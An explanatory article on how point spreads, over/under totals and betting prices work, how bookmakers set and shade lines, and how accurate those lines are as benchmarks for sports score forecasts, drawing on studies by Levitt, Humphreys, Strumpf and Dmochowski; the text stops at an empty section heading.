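# Point spreads and over/under totals as a benchmark for sports score forecasts

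## What point spreads, totals and betting prices are

Bookmakers (companies that take bets, called sportsbooks in the US) publish a point spread and an over/under total before a game. The point spread is a handicap on the difference between the two teams' scores, and the total is a threshold for their sum. People bet on either side of each number, especially in high-scoring sports such as basketball and American football.

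Together, the point spread and the total also amount to a forecast of the score, which makes them useful outside betting. They are the obvious benchmark for anyone who wants to know how well a statistical model or an AI system predicts basketball scores. Defining what it means for a model to do better or worse than them takes some care, because bookmakers post these numbers in order to take bets, and anyone who wants a forecast has to extract it from them.

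### One game and its bets

Suppose the Los Angeles Lakers host the Cleveland Cavaliers in an NBA basketball game, and a bookmaker posts the Lakers at -4.5 with a total of 210.5. These numbers come from *Incorporating Side Information in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Dahl and Murray, 2010), which models NBA scores and compares the predictions with betting lines.

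The -4.5 is the home spread, which is added to the home team's score before the two scores are compared, as *Predicting the NFL using Twitter* (2013) describes for American football. A negative home spread means that the home team is the favourite, here by 4.5 points, and a positive one means that the visitors are. A team that wins after this adjustment "covers" the spread. A bet on the "over" wins if the two teams together score more than the total, here 210.5, and a bet on the "under" wins if they score less. A third common bet, the moneyline, has no handicap and pays whoever picked the winner of the game.

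Four possible final scores, with the Lakers' points first, show how the bets come apart:

| Final score | Winning margin | Score after the spread | Team that covers | Combined score | Winning total bet | Winning moneyline bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 to 105 | 3 | 103.5 to 105 | Cavaliers | 213 | over | Lakers |
| 99 to 103 | -4 | 94.5 to 103 | Cavaliers | 202 | under | Cavaliers |
| 104 to 99 | 5 | 99.5 to 99 | Lakers | 203 | under | Lakers |
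| 115 to 101 | 14 | 110.5 to 101 | Lakers | 216 | over | Lakers |

If the Lakers win 108 to 105, they fail to cover the spread, so a bet on the Cavaliers with the spread pays even though the Cavaliers lost. If the Lakers win 104 to 99, they cover by half a point. The winning margin in the table is home points minus away points, so it is negative when the visitors win.

The winning margin predicted by the line is the home spread with its sign reversed, so a home spread of -4.5 predicts a margin of +4.5. Some researchers avoid the reversal by storing the spread as a predicted margin. Dmochowski (2023), in *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting*, writes +3 where a bookmaker would post -3 for the home team, because he treats the number as an estimate of the margin. Either convention is fine, but a researcher who mixes them up will read a 4.5-point home favourite as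 a 4.5-point underdog. That is a nine-point error, and the error is larger for more lopsided matches.

The half points in -4.5 and 210.5 ensure that every bet has a winner, since no team can win by exactly 4.5 points. Bookmakers also post whole numbers, and then the result can land exactly on the line. Bettors call this a push, and the bookmaker returns the stakes. DraftKings' *Betting Rules* (2024) gives the examples of a team at -3.0 that wins 27 to 24 and a total of 128.0 in a game that ends 64 to 64. Anyone counting how often a model picked the right side has to decide how to treat pushes. The usual choices are to drop them or to count each as half a success, and a paper should state which it used.

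Bets on a full basketball game include overtime, according to *Basketball*, a settlement guide from the odds data provider OpticOdds. A model that forecasts only the 48 minutes of regulation in an NBA game is therefore predicting a slightly different quantity from the one behind the bookmaker's spread or total. If the game goes to overtime, the difference in the combined score can be large.

A "line" is a posted spread or total, and it can change before the game. Moskowitz's *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* describes how bookmakers post an opening line, may move it as bets and news come in, and stop at a closing line when the game starts. The period from opening to close is about six days in the National Football League (NFL) and often only a few hours in the NBA. A bettor keeps the line that was posted when he placed the bet.

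### Prices, the break-even rate and the vig

A bet has a price as well as a line. American bookmakers write prices as signed whole numbers based on 100. Under the house rules of the bookmaker Fanatics Sportsbook (2025), a customer stakes $150 for every $100 he wants to win at -150, and wins $140 for every $100 staked at +140. Most of the rest of the world uses decimal prices, which give the total returned per unit staked, including the stake. Whelan (2026), in *Betting with a Point Spread*, converts both sides of one NBA moneyline: Orlando at -290 becomes 1 + 100/290 = 1.34, and Washington at +235 becomes 1 + 235/100 = 3.35.

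The standard price on a spread or a total is -110 on both sides. A $110 bet at that price returns $210 if it wins (the stake plus $100), nothing if it loses, and $110 on a push. In decimal form, the price is 210/110 ≈ 1.909.

How often must he win in order not to lose money? Call the chance of winning *p* and leave pushes aside. He gains $100 with probability *p* and loses $110 with probability 1 - *p*, so he breaks even when

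100*p* = 110(1 - *p*), which gives *p* = 110/210 = 0.524.

This is the 52.4% that appears throughout the literature on sports forecasting. The same reasoning works for any price, and the shortcut is to divide one by the decimal price (1/1.909 is again 0.524). This gives the price's implied probability, the chance of winning that would make a bet at that price fair.

When both sides are priced at -110, each has an implied probability of 52.4%. Together these make 104.8%, although the real probabilities of two opposite outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. The excess is the vig (short for vigorish), the commission that the bookmaker builds into the prices. *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) lists three quantities that people call the vig: the 4.8% excess; the 10% surcharge on the stake ($110 to win $100); and the hold, the share of all stakes the bookmaker keeps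 when the books balance. If two people bet $110 each on opposite sides, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, a hold of 4.5%. The same bet can therefore be described as having "a 4.5% commission" or "a 4.8% vig".

Someone judging forecasts rather than betting needs to be careful with success rates between 50% and 52.4%, which can reflect skill without being profitable. Picking sides of the spread by coin flip would be right half the time. A model that picks the right side 51% of the time over many thousands of games has some skill, but a bettor who followed it at -110 would lose money. Dmochowski (2023) shows that when the home team's true chance of covering is between 47.6% and 52.4%, no bet on either team has a positive expected profit. Failing to make money against the lines therefore doesn't prove that they are exactly right, because their errors may be too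 small to profit from.

A moneyline bet accounts for the difference between the teams through the prices instead of a handicap. In Whelan's Orlando game, the spread is 7.5 points with both teams at -110, so a spread bet on Orlando pays only if Orlando wins by at least eight. A moneyline bet on Orlando pays if Orlando wins by any margin. The moneyline prices imply probabilities of 74.4% for Orlando and 29.9% for Washington, a sum of 104.2%, which includes the vig. *Converting College Football Point Spread Differentials to Probability* (Sides, Harvill and Sides, 2022) gives the example of a closer game at -120 and +110, where the break-even rates are 54.5% and 47.6%. Someone who thinks the favourite has a 54% chance should bet on neither team, because 54% and the other team's 46% are both below the break-even rates.

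Spread prices are not always -110 either. Whelan notes that when bookmakers still think one team is more likely to cover, they may offer a slightly worse price on it, and that they move the spread once the gap between the two prices grows too wide. A spread of -7 at uneven prices is therefore a somewhat different forecast from -7 at even prices, and a data set that keeps the lines but not the prices misses that difference. In baseball and hockey, nearly all the information is in the price. In Moskowitz's data, every favourite in the two sports' major North American leagues has a spread of -1.5, so only the payouts distinguish strong favourites from weak ones. Combining the spread and total to predict a score therefore suits basketball and American football much better.

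### The lines as a benchmark

A benchmark is a reference forecast for the same games, used for comparison with the forecast being tested. Without one, it is hard to tell how good a model is. If its predicted basketball margins miss by ten points on average, that could be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the games were.

Researchers like to use betting lines as a benchmark because bookmakers publish them before almost every game in the major leagues, so anyone can collect them and nobody can adjust them after the result. Bookmakers and bettors also have money at stake, which gives them a reason to correct careless lines.

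Betting lines are available for a large number of games. *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) used the point spread for every men's game in the top division of American college basketball since the 2002–03 season, all from one website. Moskowitz collected closing prices for 59,592 professional games in four sports. Adams and colleagues chose NBA scores as a test problem partly because betting lines provided expert predictions.

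A benchmark also helps compare models that were tested on different games. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) had this problem with earlier tennis models, each tested on its own set of tournaments. The paper treated the bookmakers as the "gold-standard benchmark" and rated every model by its distance from them. If a model picked the winner in 66% of its matches and the bookmakers did so in 70% of the same matches, the difference is -4 percentage points. This assumes that a four-point gap is equally hard to close everywhere, which is doubtful, but it is better than comparing raw percentages from different years.

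For sports without a useful point spread, researchers use betting prices as the benchmark. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, explain the usual justification, which is that if the odds already reflect all the relevant information about a match, a forecaster who uses them accounts for injuries, form and home advantage without modelling any of them. Whether the odds do reflect all that information has to be tested, and depends partly on how bookmakers set them. Researchers have recently begun to use the same benchmark for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compares the forecasts of seven such models with bookmakers' closing odds over 104 soccer matches.

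### One score or a distribution

A betting line is a forecast, and forecasts are either point forecasts or probability forecasts. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines a point forecast as a single number for the expected or most likely outcome. A probability forecast gives a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that for a yes-or-no event this distribution reduces to one number, the probability of a yes. "The Lakers will win 110 to 104" is a point forecast, and "the Lakers have a 65% chance of winning" is a probability forecast of the winner. A probability forecast of the score has to assign a probability to every possible pair of scores, such as 110 to 104 or 99 to 103.

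Forecasters generally prefer distributions, because the future is uncertain and a forecast should show how uncertain. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) treats this as the ideal but accepts that many practical situations call for a single value, for reasons that include decision making, reporting rules and tradition. The betting line is one such case. A spread of -4.5 for the Lakers and a total of 210.5 imply a single pair of team scores, 107.5 for the Lakers and 103 for the Cavaliers. The two lines don't show how far the real score is likely to stray from that pair.

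Adams and colleagues ran into this limit. Their model produced a joint distribution over the two teams' scores, and they judged it by the share of winners it got wrong, the size of its score error, and the probability it gave to the actual scores. They could compare the first two with the bookmakers' figures, but they had no bookmakers' figure for the third and could only compare versions of their model with one another.

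Even when a model gives only point forecasts, it can beat the line on some measures and lose to it on others in the same game. Suppose a model predicts 109 to 110 for the Lakers and Cavaliers, and the game ends 99 to 103. Unlike the line, the model predicted the right winner. Its margin was also on the right side of the spread, since the Cavaliers covered. But its combined score of 219 was over the total, and the game went under. Its team scores missed by 10 and 7 points, while those implied by the line missed by 8.5 and 0. If the model had also given the Cavaliers a 55% chance of winning, neither the spread nor the total would provide a probability to compare with that, but the moneyline would after the vig was removed.

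## How bookmakers set the lines

### The opening line and its movement

Oddsmakers usually base the opening line on ratings that measure each team's strength in points. If an oddsmaker thinks the Lakers are 2 points better than the Cavaliers on a neutral court and that playing at home is worth another 2.5, the initial spread for a Lakers home game is Lakers -4.5. The oddsmaker then adjusts the spread for injuries and rest, and estimates the total from how much the two teams tend to score and concede. Once betting opens, traders (the staff who manage the lines) can move the spread, the total, or the price of either.

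Whelan (2026), in *The Book Balancing Myth*, writes the pricing step as a formula. If *p* is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance that a bet wins, and *m* is the profit margin he wants, then the decimal price is

*D* = (1 - *m*)/*p*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.045, this gives 1.91, the standard -110. On a spread or a total, the bookmaker can keep that price on both sides and look for the line at which *p* is one half. On a moneyline, he has to set the price from his estimate of *p*.

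Many bookmakers make no forecast of their own. Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, studied the records of six illegal bookmakers arrested in and around New York in the late 1990s. All six subscribed to a service that relayed Las Vegas odds in real time. At one small operation, the Las Vegas spread accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the spreads offered. So averaging the lines of ten bookmakers removes much less error than averaging ten independent forecasts would.

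Lines in American football usually move little after they open. Bookmakers post NFL lines on Sunday evening or Monday morning. *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits* (Humphreys, 2010) found that 28% of spreads in the 2005 to 2008 seasons never changed during the week. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) found an average of 1.4 changes per game in the last five days, and 85% of the changes were by half a point. Tuesday's spread was within a point of the final one in 90% of games. Baseball prices move more often, about three times in the seven hours during which the largest bookmaker Strumpf studied took bets.

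Bookmakers move lines when news breaks, such as a player's injury, and may also move them in response to bets. If most of the bets are on the Lakers, the bookmaker may conclude that his line is wrong, he may move it only to attract some bets on the Cavaliers, or he may be content to leave it where it is. Economists have disagreed about which of these describes real bookmakers, and the answer affects how far a line should be read as a forecast.

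### The balanced-book account

For decades, the standard view in economics was that a bookmaker acts as a broker who wants equal money on both sides of every game, so that the losers' stakes pay the winners and he keeps the vig whatever the result. Whelan finds this view in a 1967 paper by Lyn Pankoff, and Humphreys writes that nearly every paper on point spreads from the three decades before his included some version of it.

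A bookmaker avoids the risk of a loss by balancing the money bet on each side. With $66,000 staked on the Lakers and $44,000 on the Cavaliers at -110, he loses $16,000 if the Lakers cover, because he keeps $44,000 and pays out $60,000 in winnings. If the Cavaliers cover, he keeps $66,000, pays out $40,000, and makes $26,000. With $55,000 on each side, he makes $5,000 either way. Humphreys calculates that the bookmaker is certain of a profit only when each team's share of the money is between 47.6% and 52.4%.

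A bookmaker who wants balanced betting moves the line when much more money is bet on one side than the other. He might move the Lakers from -4.5 to -5.5, which makes them less attractive and the Cavaliers more so. Oxera's *At odds with reality?* (2006) points out that this takes little forecasting skill. The bookmaker needs some judgement to set the first price, and after that he only has to adjust it in response to the bets.

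This account also explains how a line could become accurate without the bookmaker knowing much about basketball. If the Lakers ought to be favoured by 7 and he posts them at -4.5, well-informed bettors will back them. More money then comes in on the Lakers than on their opponents, and he moves the line until those bettors stop. The closing line would then reflect what the best-informed bettors know. That would make it an excellent benchmark if bookmakers behaved this way and informed bettors supplied enough of the money.

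### Why an accurate line marks the median

When both sides of a bet have the same price, an accurate line gives each side the same chance of winning. For a point spread, this means the winning margin is as likely to fall above the predicted margin as below it, so the predicted margin is the median of the winning margin. Likewise, an accurate total is the median of the combined score.

The line depends on the median outcome rather than the mean, because a bet pays the same whether a team covers by half a point or by thirty. Suppose a game has five equally likely combined scores: 200, 205, 210, 215 and, with overtime, 240. The median is 210 and the mean is 214. If the bookmaker posts 210, the over and the under each win in two cases out of five, and the fifth is a push. If he posts 214, the under wins in three cases out of five, and someone who bets $110 to win $100 on it expects to gain 0.6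 × $100 - 0.4 × $110 = $16. Bettors who noticed would keep taking the under until he lowered the number.

When the two prices differ, the line marks a point of the distribution other than the median. A home team at -120 against visitors at +100 has a 52.2% chance of covering once the vig is divided out, so the spread is roughly the 48th percentile of its winning margin. A line also minimises a different kind of error from the one RMSE measures, which matters when researchers compare its accuracy with a model's.

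A line that splits the money evenly can be inaccurate, because it is the median of the bettors' opinions, weighted by stake, and those opinions can be wrong. Suppose -4.5 is accurate for the Lakers, but 60% of the money would back them at that number because they have more fans. To balance his book, the bookmaker might have to move the line to -6, where the Lakers would cover less than half the time. In Humphreys' model, balancing the book maximises the bookmaker's expected profit only if bettors judge each team's chances correctly.

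Informed bettors could push the line back by taking the Cavaliers at +6, but several things limit how much they will bet. At -110, they have no reason to bet unless the Cavaliers' chance of covering exceeds 52.4%. Paul and Weinbach suggest in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?* that these bettors may also lack the money to outweigh the public. Bookmakers cap the size of bets and can refuse customers, and a strategy with a small edge can lose money over a whole season.

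### Levitt's evidence that bookmakers take positions

Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, argued that bookmakers do not try to balance their books. They predict games better than their customers do and know which teams their customers like, so they can earn more by shading the line slightly against the popular side and accepting unequal betting on the two sides.

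To test this, Levitt needed to know how much people bet on each side, which bookmakers rarely reveal. As a substitute, he used picks from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 NFL season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread for 17 weeks. The organisers returned all the fees as prizes, with 60% of the pool going to the entrant with the most correct picks. The contest gave him 19,770 picks on 242 games.

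The picks were far from balanced. In the median game, nearly two thirds of them were on the same team, and in almost a tenth of games more than 80% were. Only a fifth of games had 50% to 55% of the picks on the more popular team. If entrants had picked by coin flip, about two thirds of games would have been that close.

Levitt found that the imbalance in the bets was easy to predict, which it should not have been if the bookmaker was trying to balance them and failing. Favourites drew 60.6% of the picks, and favourites playing away drew 68.2%. The size of the spread, the week of the season and the identity of the teams together accounted for almost half of the variation in the favourite's share. The bookmaker knew all of this when he posted the line and could have used it to even out the betting.

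Favourites, the more popular teams with bettors, also did slightly worse than they should have, covering the spread in 48.2% of 4,793 games over 21 seasons. Always betting on underdogs would have won 51.8% of bets, just short of the 52.4% needed to break even. Levitt took this as a sign that bookmakers shade the line about as far as they can without making a simple betting rule profitable. Home underdogs were an exception, covering 53.3% of the time, but Inpredictable (2013), a sports statistics site, concluded from data up to 2012 that they were no longer a good bet.

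Levitt calculates that if the bets on each type of team had won as often as that type of team covered, 49.45% of bets would have won instead of 50%. The bookmaker's profit on each bet to win $100 would then rise 23%, from $5.00 to $6.16 (0.5055 × $110 - 0.4945 × $100). The extra risk is small, because the results of different games are nearly independent and mostly cancel out over a season of 250 games. Levitt estimates that a bookmaker who took such positions on every game would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

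The data have weaknesses, some of which Levitt lists. Entrants staked nothing on any single game, and because the prizes went mostly to the very top, they had a reason to pick teams their rivals would avoid. That should have made the picks more balanced than ordinary betting, so it doesn't explain the imbalance. A more serious problem is that the entrants won 50.1% of their picks. At that rate, the bookmaker would have made about $4.80 per bet, less than from a balanced book. The 23% is therefore what shading could earn if bets were unrelated to the results, and in this contest there seems to have been a weak relationship in the bettors' favour. Levitt could not establish statistically whether it was real or due to luck.

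### Evidence from bookmakers' own customers

Paul and Weinbach repeated the test with real money, using the percentage of dollars that the online bookmaker Sportsbook.com published for each side of all 256 regular-season NFL games of 2006–07. They estimated that a home team favoured by 3 points attracted about 56% of the money, a home team favoured by 7 about 61%, and a visiting team favoured by 3 over 72%. Betting on totals was also uneven. A typical total of 40.5 drew 63% of the money on the over, apparently because people like betting on points being scored.

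The 2006 season was very profitable for anyone on the bookmaker's side. When at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog covered in 66 of 103 games. This is weaker support for Levitt than it looks, because Paul and Weinbach happened to study the year in which favourites did worst. In Humphreys' data, favourites covered 55% of the time in 2005, 42% in 2006, 51% in 2007 and 49% in 2008. A bookmaker with the same lopsided book would have done badly in 2005.

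Humphreys used average betting percentages from four online bookmakers over those four seasons. About 61% of bets were on the favourite each year, and in nine out of ten games the split was too uneven to guarantee a profit. He then simulated the bookmakers' returns, assuming equal stakes on every game and that everyone bet at the closing spread. The returns by season were 3.7%, 7.7%, 5.0% and 5.5%, compared with 5% for a balanced book. They averaged 5.5%, with a standard error of more than one percentage point because returns vary so much from game to game. So there is good evidence that these bookmakers took positions, but very little that doing so raised their returns. The lines were still close to unbiased predictions of the margin.

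Paul and Weinbach later found unbalanced betting elsewhere. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach (2008) report that favourites drew a disproportionate share of bets at four bookmakers over three seasons, and that this share grew with each extra point of the spread. In *Sportsbook Behavior in the NCAA Football Betting Market*, Paul and Weinbach (2009) report similar results for college football. Because a count of bets may miss a few very large bets on the other side, Paul and Weinbach (2011) examined both the number of bets and the dollars bet in *NFL bettor biases and price setting*, and found that neither was balanced.

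Strumpf's illegal bookmakers are useful because their records include the actual bets and the resulting positions. The largest took about half a million dollars in bets a day, and its daily revenue had an expected standard deviation of $70,000. It never reduced its risk by passing bets on to another bookmaker, which is called laying off, and it barely moved its prices. When it stood to lose $25,000 on a team, it changed the price by less than two points on the moneyline scale, where a move from -150 to -152 is two points.

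These bookmakers did shade their lines when they were confident which team their customers would back. The small operation that otherwise copied Las Vegas moved its spreads by about a point against New York teams. The largest one charged some individuals more than others, and Strumpf estimates that loyal Yankees fans paid an extra 4.2 cents per dollar to bet on their team. A local bookmaker's line can therefore be a worse forecast for the home-town team than a national bookmaker's. Strumpf acknowledges that bookmakers caught by the police may not be typical, but legal bookmakers describe their work similarly. Jay Kornegay, a Las Vegas bookmaker quoted by Whelan, says he tries to be "in the best possible position to win, not necessarily balancing both sides".

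However, a bookmaker can take a position without shading the line. Whelan describes a study of a German bookmaker's soccer totals in which about 80% of the money was on the over. The bookmaker had not adjusted the odds to discourage the over, and bets on the two sides had equal average returns. He posted fair odds and accepted large swings in profit from game to game. This is the best case for someone who wants a forecast, because the lopsided betting has not affected the line.

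### The profit–bias identity

Dmochowski's 2026 paper gives a formula that separates these possibilities. Dmochowski starts from the money on the losing side. Let φ be the profit on a winning stake of one unit, so that φ = 100/110 = 0.909 at -110, and let *Q* be the expected share of the money that ends up on the losing side. The bookmaker keeps *Q* and pays out φ(1 - *Q*), so per unit staked his expected profit is

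*Q* - φ(1 - *Q*) = (1 + φ)*Q* - φ.

If half of the money loses, the bookmaker's profit is (1 - φ)/2, or 4.5%, of the total amount bet, where φ is the profit paid per dollar on a winning bet (about 0.91). This percentage is called the hold. The bookmaker earns more than the hold only if more than half of the money is on losing bets.

That can happen in two ways, and three quantities describe them. The shading, θ, is the probability that the home team fails to cover, minus one half. It is positive when the line is set too far against the home team. The lean, λ, is the home team's share of the money bet, minus one half. Finally, δ measures whether the money is related to the result. It is the home team's average share of the money in games where it fails to cover, minus its average share in games where it covers.

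Leave δ aside for a moment. The home team fails to cover with probability ½ + θ, and its backers then lose a share ½ + λ of the money. It covers with probability ½ - θ, and the other side loses ½ - λ. Adding these up gives

*Q* = (½ + θ)(½ + λ) + (½ - θ)(½ - λ) = ½ + 2θλ.

If the money is connected with the result, a covariance term joins this one, and the full formula for a game without pushes is

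expected profit = (1 - φ)/2 + 2(1 + φ) × [θλ + *F*(1 - *F*)δ],

where *F* = ½ + θ is the probability that the home team fails to cover. Levitt's formula is the special case in which δ is zero.

If a bookmaker shades the line by 0.02, so that the home team covers 48% of the time, and 65% of the money is on the home team (a lean of 0.15), his extra profit is 2 × 1.909 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.0115. This raises his earnings from 4.5% of the stakes to about 5.7%. Because shading and lean are multiplied together, a lean of any size adds nothing on average if the line is accurate, and shading adds nothing if the money is balanced.

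The covariance term, by contrast, can cost the bookmaker money even when he has the median right on average. If the home team's share of the money is 5 percentage points higher in the games it covers than in those it doesn't, δ is -0.05. The term then costs him 2 × 1.909 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 4.8% of the stakes, which is more than the whole hold. A small amount of well-informed money is therefore expensive, and the bookmaker has a strong reason to learn from it and correct his line. Levitt's contest entrants, who won slightly more often than their teams' popularity would predict, are an example of a small negative δ.

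Dmochowski tested the formula on 1,139 Major League Baseball games from the summer of 2026, using the shares of money that DraftKings published every hour. He chose the run line, baseball's version of the spread. Its handicap is always 1.5 runs, so he measured both shading and lean against the probability that the prices imply after removing the vig.

The public strongly preferred favourites, whose share of the money exceeded their implied probability of covering by 30 percentage points when they were the home team and by 25 when they were the visitors. With a preference that large, every percentage point of shading towards it would have earned the bookmaker another 1.35% of the stakes. Dmochowski estimated the actual profit at 5.2% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 9.4%), compared with a hold of 4.4%. He also compared the implied probabilities directly with the results and found an average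 error of half a percentage point, well within chance.

Across all games, the home team's share of the money was 5.8 percentage points higher when it failed to cover the spread. This difference disappeared when Dmochowski analysed games with home favourites and games with visiting favourites separately. Home favourites attracted most of the money and also failed to cover a little more often, so pooling the two groups created a connection that neither had on its own. He warns that several earlier tests of betting markets may have made the same mistake, because they also pooled their games.

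He also checked whether betting moved the prices. When the implied probability of the home team rose by one percentage point, the team's share of the bets fell by about 0.2 percentage points over the next few hours. A change in the share of bets had no detectable effect on the price. This is hard to reconcile with a bookmaker constantly rebalancing, although a bookmaker might still respond to a few customers he respects while ignoring the total.

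The test can't rule out that baseball lines were shaded by as much as Levitt described. Dmochowski's data are compatible with shading of up to 3.7 percentage points towards the popular side, and Levitt's favourites fell short of 50% by 1.8 points. The test also has almost no power against errors unrelated to the public's lean. In simulations, it detected a five-point error 88% of the time when the error was aligned with the money and 6% of the time when it wasn't. The data cover about eleven weeks of one sport at one bookmaker and don't include the dollar amounts for each game.

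### What shading costs a forecaster

When a betting line is used as a benchmark, the effect of shading can be measured as the line's distance from the true median. In the NFL, Humphreys' figures imply that the actual margin varies around the closing spread with a standard deviation of between 12 and 14 points, depending on the season. If the standard deviation is 13.4 and margins follow a normal curve, each point of margin near the middle contains about 0.399/13.4 = 0.03 of the probability. Shading of 0.02 in probability would then put the line about 0.02/0.03, or two thirds of a point, from the median.

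Shading hardly affects the size of the errors. If it is uncorrelated with the rest of the error, their squares add, and the RMSE rises from 13.4 to √(13.4² + 0.67²) = 13.42. Even a shading of 3.7 percentage points, the largest consistent with Dmochowski's baseball data, would be about 1.2 points in the NFL and would raise the RMSE only to 13.46. Removing the shading therefore cannot explain how a model beats the closing spread by half a point of RMSE.

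Counting how often a model picks the right side of the spread is much more sensitive to shading. If bookmakers shade the spread enough to lower favourites' chance of covering it by 0.02, from 50% to 48%, a rule that always picks the underdog will be right 52% of the time without using any other information about the teams. A researcher who finds a similar success rate should check how often the model picked underdogs and compare its success rate with that of always picking them.

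## How accurate the lines are, and which one to use

### Testing a line for bias

A biased line misses in the same direction again and again. The standard way to look for this is a regression of the result on the forecast. Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), in *Issues in Sports Forecasting*, give the usual form for point spreads:

actual margin = *a* + *b* × predicted margin + error.

The predicted margin is the home spread with its sign reversed. If the line is unbiased, regressing the actual margin on the predicted margin gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. If *a* is -1, home teams do a point worse on average than the line predicts, whatever the line is. If *b* is 0.9, the line exaggerates the difference between the teams, and home teams favoured by ten win by nine on average. Researchers test both values together and call the line biased if they can reject the pair.

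Football and basketball lines usually pass tests for bias. Stekler and colleagues report that most studies of the NFL do not reject an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They found no significant bias in basketball either, although the lines may slightly underestimate home advantage and large favourites may attract too much money. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review, describes three NFL studies from 1988, 1990 and 2006, none of which found strong evidence against the market.

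Passing the test is limited evidence that a forecast is accurate. With the spreads and errors typical of the NFL, one season of 256 games gives the slope a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to reliably distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.8. The test also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Predictions based only on each team's record from last season could be unbiased, but they would still miss by more than the bookmaker's.

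### Comparing the line with the median result

In his 2023 paper, Dmochowski compared NFL lines with the median result, which an accurate line should match. A single game has only one result, so its median can't be observed. He therefore grouped all 5,412 regular-season games from 2002 to 2022 by spread and assumed that the margins within a group came from the same distribution. He kept only spreads that occurred at least 100 times, which left 21 groups containing 3,843 games, from visitors favoured by 7 to home teams favoured by 10. For totals he had 24 groups containing 4,300 games, from 37 to 49 points.

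NFL margins bunch at numbers such as 3 and 7 because of the way teams score, so he smoothed each group's results before taking the median. He also resampled each group 1,000 times to estimate how much the median could vary by chance. Home teams favoured by 6, for example, had a median margin of about 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 6.3. The interval includes 6, so this group gives no clear evidence that the line was wrong.

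Dmochowski then ran the bias regression on the group medians, and both lines passed the test. The spread explained 86% of the variation in the median margin, with a slope of 0.93 (0.81 to 1.04) and an intercept of -0.41 (-1.03 to 0.16). The total explained 79% of the variation in the median combined score. Its slope was between 0.72 and 1.02, which may mean that bookmakers set low totals slightly too low and high totals slightly too high.

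Even perfect lines would have scored less than 100%, because each median comes from about 180 games, and luck alone moves the median of 180 margins by a little over a point. A rough calculation puts the highest score to expect at about 93% for spreads and 89% for totals, so the lines came fairly close to those figures.

The two exceptions were home teams favoured by 5, whose median margin was only 2.4, and games with an over/under total of 47, whose median combined score was 43.5. With 95% intervals and more than 20 groups each of spreads and totals, chance would produce about one exception of each kind.

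In the same data, the result of a test depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. The average combined score was 44.43 and the average total was 43.80. The gap of 0.63 points is more than three standard errors, so someone comparing the averages would conclude that bookmakers set totals too low. But the medians of the 24 groups differ from their totals by less than 0.1 points on average. A few very high-scoring games probably pull the mean above the median, and the line is closer to the median.

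### How wrong a line can stay

Dmochowski also calculated how large an error in the line must be before someone can profit from it. He moved the line one, two and three points away from each group's median and worked out the expected profit from betting on the better side at -110. When the line equals the median, the bettor loses 4.5% of his stake on average. With an error of one point he gains about 2%, with two points 9%, and with three points 15%. For totals, a one-point error gives him a gain of about 1.5%.

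These profits assume that the bettor already knows which lines are wrong and in which direction. That is hard to know, so the result doesn't show that NFL betting is easily profitable. It is more useful as an estimate of how far a line can drift before someone has a reason to correct it. Each point near the median holds about 3% of the probability, so a bettor breaks even when the line is wrong by about 0.8 points, and smaller errors can persist.

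### Why single games still miss by 13 points

The figure of 86% is about the medians of large groups, and single games are much less predictable. In Dmochowski's 5,412 games, the actual margin had a standard deviation of 14.68 points and the spread had one of 5.97. If the spread is unbiased, the margin is the spread's prediction plus an error unrelated to it, so the variances add up:

14.68² = 5.97² + residual variance, or 215.5 = 35.6 + 179.9.

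The spread therefore explains 35.6/215.5, or about 16%, of the variance in single games. The residual has a standard deviation of √179.9 = 13.4 points, nearly two touchdowns. The same calculation for totals, using standard deviations of 14.13 and 4.80, shows that the line explains 12% of the variance and leaves a residual standard deviation of 13.3 points.

Both percentages are correct, and they differ because of averaging. A fumble or a missed kick can swing one game by ten points. Across 180 games, luck mostly cancels out and leaves the difference in strength between the teams, which the line captures well.

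A model that explains 16% of the variance in NFL margins is about as good as the point spread, although 16% might seem low. If a model explains 40%, it almost certainly has a mistake, such as an input that contains information from the game itself.

Szalkowski and Nelson (2012), in *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games*, measured the residual in 2,560 games from 2002 to 2011. Its standard deviation was 13.59 points and its mean was almost exactly zero.

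### Whether the typical miss has shrunk

The NFL lines miss by about as much as they did in the late 1970s. Football Perspective, a football statistics site, found that spreads missed by an average of 10.4 points in either direction from 1978 to 1982, and by 10.3 points in the five seasons to 2016. The most accurate season since 1978 was 2016, at 9.0 points, but the least accurate was 2014. Szalkowski and Nelson likewise compare their standard deviation of 13.59 with one of 13.86 in the early 1980s.

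Bookmakers may have improved their football lines substantially over the past forty years without the data showing it, because luck in the results hides the improvement. If the line was typically two points away from the true median in 1980 and is exactly right today, the RMSE would have fallen only from √(13.4² + 2²) = 13.55 to 13.4. A single season's RMSE has a standard error of about 0.6, so the change would be invisible from year to year and hard to see even over five seasons.

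In a student thesis on baseball moneylines from 1977 to 2018, Bouchard (2019) found that the lines became more accurate, and linked the gain to better and more accessible information in the 1990s and early 2000s.

### Known biases and how long they lasted

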